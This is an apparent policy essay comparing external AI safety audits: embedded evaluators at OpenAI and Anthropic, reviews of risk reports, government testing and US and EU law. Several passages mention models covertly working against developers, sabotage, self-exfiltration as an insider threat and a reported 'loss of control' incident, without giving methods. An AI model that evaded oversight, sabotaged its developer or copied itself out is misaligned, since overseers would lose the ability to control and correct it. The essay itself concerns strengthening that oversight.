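Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their assignments:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
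- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, concentrating on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which builds tools for studying the inside of a model, will analyze training runs. Its "primary audience" is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish.

Goodfire's work sounds more like consulting than auditing, since OpenAI will use the findings to debug models. The other three have clearer questions to answer. Apollo's terms are the easiest to compare with METR's at Anthropic, because Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* give many details.

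| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Agreed claims, models and periods |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Information it considers infeasible to share, a security risk or intellectual property |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff chosen by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest others |
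| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions that METR may question publicly | Independent conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence published |

Apollo did win two useful protections. OpenAI agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work.

The restrictions on conversations are a serious weakness. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo's staff have to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told the station that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An evaluator investigating why OpenAI's staff let the ExploitGym run continue in June would want to read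 the messages they sent one another that day and then talk to them without a manager's help.

OpenAI replies that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. It gives assessors valuable material, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a footnote in which OpenAI says METR's assessment will be narrower than METR proposed.

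Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He also notes that OpenAI tied the programme to the White House accord without mentioning the pledge. His conclusion seems right, because employees, unlike the assessors, can ask a colleague an awkward question without first getting that colleague approved.

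The terms for outside audits have improved since the summer. In the pilot that METR and Redwood Research ran at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, two researchers wrote a 61-page report for the company but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact it, and the researchers could not independently disclose the redactions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

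### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR began reviewing Anthropic's risk reports before it had anyone embedded there. METR explains that Anthropic gave it three kinds of private evidence for a pilot review in 2025: existing internal documents, written answers to questions, and interviews with key employees. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, and commented on what Anthropic had cut from the public version.

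A reviewer can read an entire report and still have to trust much of the evidence behind it. The February 2026 Risk Report's section on automated research relied heavily on internal tests, a staff survey and Anthropic's own monitoring for signs of acceleration. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR says it saw some of this evidence through other work with the company but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out.

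METR also published two versions of that review because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. A review should work this way if the changes correct errors. Readers can check whether they did using the appendix where METR lists the differences between the two versions.

METR's published reviews of the August report cover automated research and misalignment, and SecureBio is covering weapons. Nobody appears to have published an outside review of how well Anthropic protects its model weights, and none of the four assignments at OpenAI is about theft. Outsiders are starting to examine containment, but they still have to rely almost entirely on the companies' own claims about protection against theft. METR's remit at Anthropic seems broad enough to include a review of that protection, although a team with a security firm's skills would be better suited to the job.

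### Government tests before release

In 2024, OpenAI promised the US AI Safety Institute early access to its next frontier model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reported. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in its study of simulated supply-chain attacks.

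These institutes can compare models from several companies under the same conditions, which no company can do with its rivals' unreleased models. But they usually see a model late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. The main model in that attack was never meant for release, so a rule that applies only before release would not have covered it.

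### What the law requires now

| Rule | Demand on security | Who checks | From | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Adequate protection of the most capable general-purpose models and the machines that hold them | European Commission, through its AI Office | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
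| California, SB 53 | Publish a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights, and follow it | Attorney general; the state's emergency office receives incident reports | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish safety protocols; report incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the financial regulator; attorney general | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
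| White House accord | Internal controls and outside assessment | Auditors the companies choose | September 2026 | None |

The European rules go furthest. The code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign its safety and security chapter can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. They must set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. The code's insider threats include a model that copies itself out of its developer's systems or sabotages its developer. Most company frameworks in 2025 did not treat an escaping agent as a security problem. Signatories must also report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days and update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security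 chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models directly or through independent experts, and request access to source code. It can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. A company with revenue of $40 billion could face a fine of $1.2 billion. The main limit is that the AI Act largely exempts research and development on models that haven't reached the market, so it may not have applied to OpenAI's July prototype.

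California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they manage the risk that a model used inside the company gets around its oversight, and it makes it a violation for a developer to break its own framework. This gives legal force to the commitments that a reader can test. It also gives companies a reason to write fewer of them, because a prosecutor can't prove that a company broke a promise to do what is "appropriate".

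SB 53 defines a reportable incident narrowly. A company has to report the theft of model weights or a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured as a result. A foreign intelligence service could apparently copy a leading model without the company having to report it, as long as nobody was hurt. Deception by a model can be reportable without any injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

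California nevertheless sued OpenAI in November over what Attorney General Rob Bonta called a "loss of control". He said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 cases. ITPro doesn't say which law the suit relies on. If it is SB 53, and a court counts each case as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $80 million, far less than it costs to train a leading model. A court order to change how the company works could matter more than the penalty.

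The White House accord, signed on 29 September by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, has no legal force. It has still had some effect, since OpenAI cites it as a reason for its November assessments. A company that ignored it would risk displeasing the president, which may deter it more than a small fine would. But the accord gives outsiders no right of access and no way to appeal if a company offers too little.

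### Laws that would create auditors

Illinois's SB 315 is the most important state law for this subject because it requires companies to undergo annual independent audits starting in 2028. How much the audits achieve will depend on whether auditors can see internal systems and whether "independent" excludes firms that also sell other services to the companies they audit.

Two California bills address who those auditors would be. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification would have helped companies defend themselves in lawsuits over harm, which would have given them a strong reason to seek it, but certifiers competing for clients would have had a reason to be lenient. AB 1405 would set up a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct. Neither bill's 2025 version required any company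 to undergo an audit. Both bills could change substantially before becoming law, so an assessor should check the current text before relying on them.

### Washington

Congress doesn't appear to have passed a law requiring audits of frontier models, though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants one. In a June essay, he wrote that the state transparency laws Anthropic had supported were no longer enough and that regulators should require technical testing of frontier models, as they do for aircraft. WPXI reports that in November he called for embedded evaluators and for rigorous testing by government agencies or organisations they license.

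According to Johnson, he also suggested that new legislation could let the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence decide when a pause is warranted. This appears to be the renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September, Trump ordered the government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) describes the change spreading through the armed forces. The Center would need a new law before it could force anyone to pause.

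The bills that would establish the Center in law fall well short of that. A House committee advanced one on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that a broader House draft would authorise $100 million a year for the Center to write voluntary standards and evaluate models. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* describes a Senate bill that also relies on voluntary standards.

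The House draft would make large developers report critical safety incidents to the federal government, but it would stop states from regulating the development of frontier models. That could remove Illinois's audit requirement without replacing it with a federal one. Amodei opposes such broad pre-emption, according to Zvi.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would create a federal agency to monitor frontier systems at every stage of their life. Advanced development would stop until the agency had its rules in place, and violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Unlike a rule tied to release, the bill would cover internal prototypes. It would also ban superintelligence permanently, which makes it much harder to pass than an audit requirement.

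Any bill that hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 lapses when the new Congress takes over. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries said in September that regulating AI would be a priority for a Democratic majority, and his party has since won one. The White House's task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and on how companies disclose breaches, according to LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026). If the 120 days began when the task force was announced on 4 October, the report is due around 1 February.

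### A yearly report or people on site

Agents change so quickly that the timing of an audit matters almost as much as its quality. Suppose an auditor reports every T months, each report appears D months after its evidence, and the time horizon doubles every d months. Just before the next report comes out, the horizon has grown since the evidence by a factor of

2^((T + D)/d)

Averaged over the whole time a report is the latest one available, the factor is

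d/(T ln 2) × (2^((T + D)/d) − 2^(D/d))

The table uses a doubling time of four months.

| Reports | Delay | Average growth since the evidence | Growth just before the next report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 3 months | 5.7 times | 13 times |
| Every six months | 2 months | 2.5 times | 4 times |
| Quarterly | 1 month | 1.6 times | 2 times |

Someone on site who checks every week is never more than about 4% behind current horizons. The delays in the table aren't pessimistic. On 5 November, METR published a review that included its view of whether Anthropic had passed its research threshold by 15 July. At this rate, horizons would have grown 1.9-fold in those 113 days. They would grow more than ninefold between December 2026 and January 2028, when Illinois's requirement begins.

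Continuous presence also lets an evaluator object before a decision takes effect. A yearly auditor would have learned only months later that OpenAI had restarted its cyber tests in July. An embedded evaluator who knew about the June alert could have asked that day why the tests were restarting.

But auditors who work in a company's office can get used to its habits. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. In 2012, the American regulator had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase, and the bank still lost more than $6 billion on trades in its London office. Those examiners had legal authority, whereas METR's access depends on a contract.

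A yearly report has the advantage of a fixed scope and a required conclusion, so a company can't wait for an awkward question to be forgotten. It suits subjects that change slowly, such as staff vetting, the storage of weights and board supervision. For agents, it should come with on-site evaluators and a new check whenever a stronger model starts training or an existing one gets wider permissions.

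### The case against strong mandates

There may be too few people who can do this work. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Covering all six of the accord's signatories would take 36 people with teams of six, or 390 with teams the size of JPMorgan's. The same few organisations also appear on both companies' lists.

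AI can help with the reading, but it isn't yet a reliable substitute for human readers. Mother Jones reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, said the AI agents used for the analysis often missed key details or were wrong and overconfident. Under the European code, a company that has looked for qualified outside evaluators in good time and found none can go ahead without them.

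The shortage of auditors is a good reason to start with the few companies with the strongest models. It's a weaker reason to delay audits, because firms won't train auditors without demand for them. Accenture's investment, for example, followed Anthropic's promise to give evaluators access.

A second objection is that every auditor is another way for secrets to get out. Companies worry that evaluators will take what they learn to a rival, and Accenture plans to work for other developers too. Attackers stole an access key for public models from METR this year and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Contractors at Anthropic's suppliers obtained a key to Mythos Preview. Requiring evaluators to work only on the company's premises and devices is a reasonable way to protect documents and code. To protect methods that evaluators can remember, the company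 has to rely on contracts and on waiting periods before they can join a competitor.

Finally, a mandatory audit can become a formality. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* quotes Amodei's warning that overly prescriptive laws may produce "safety theater". In aviation, his preferred model, American regulators let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. An AI regulator with too few experts would be tempted to delegate in the same way, and the company could then cite the official approval.

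Transformer replies that building up rules gradually is too slow if, as Amodei believes, extremely powerful AI is only a year or two away. This is a fair criticism of starting with transparency alone. But if Congress rushed to mandate audits and the auditors could only check paperwork, it would have to pass a second law to fix the problem, which would also take time. A law could reduce that risk by setting the result a company has to achieve and letting the regulator update the tests. It would also have to specify what happens when a company fails them.
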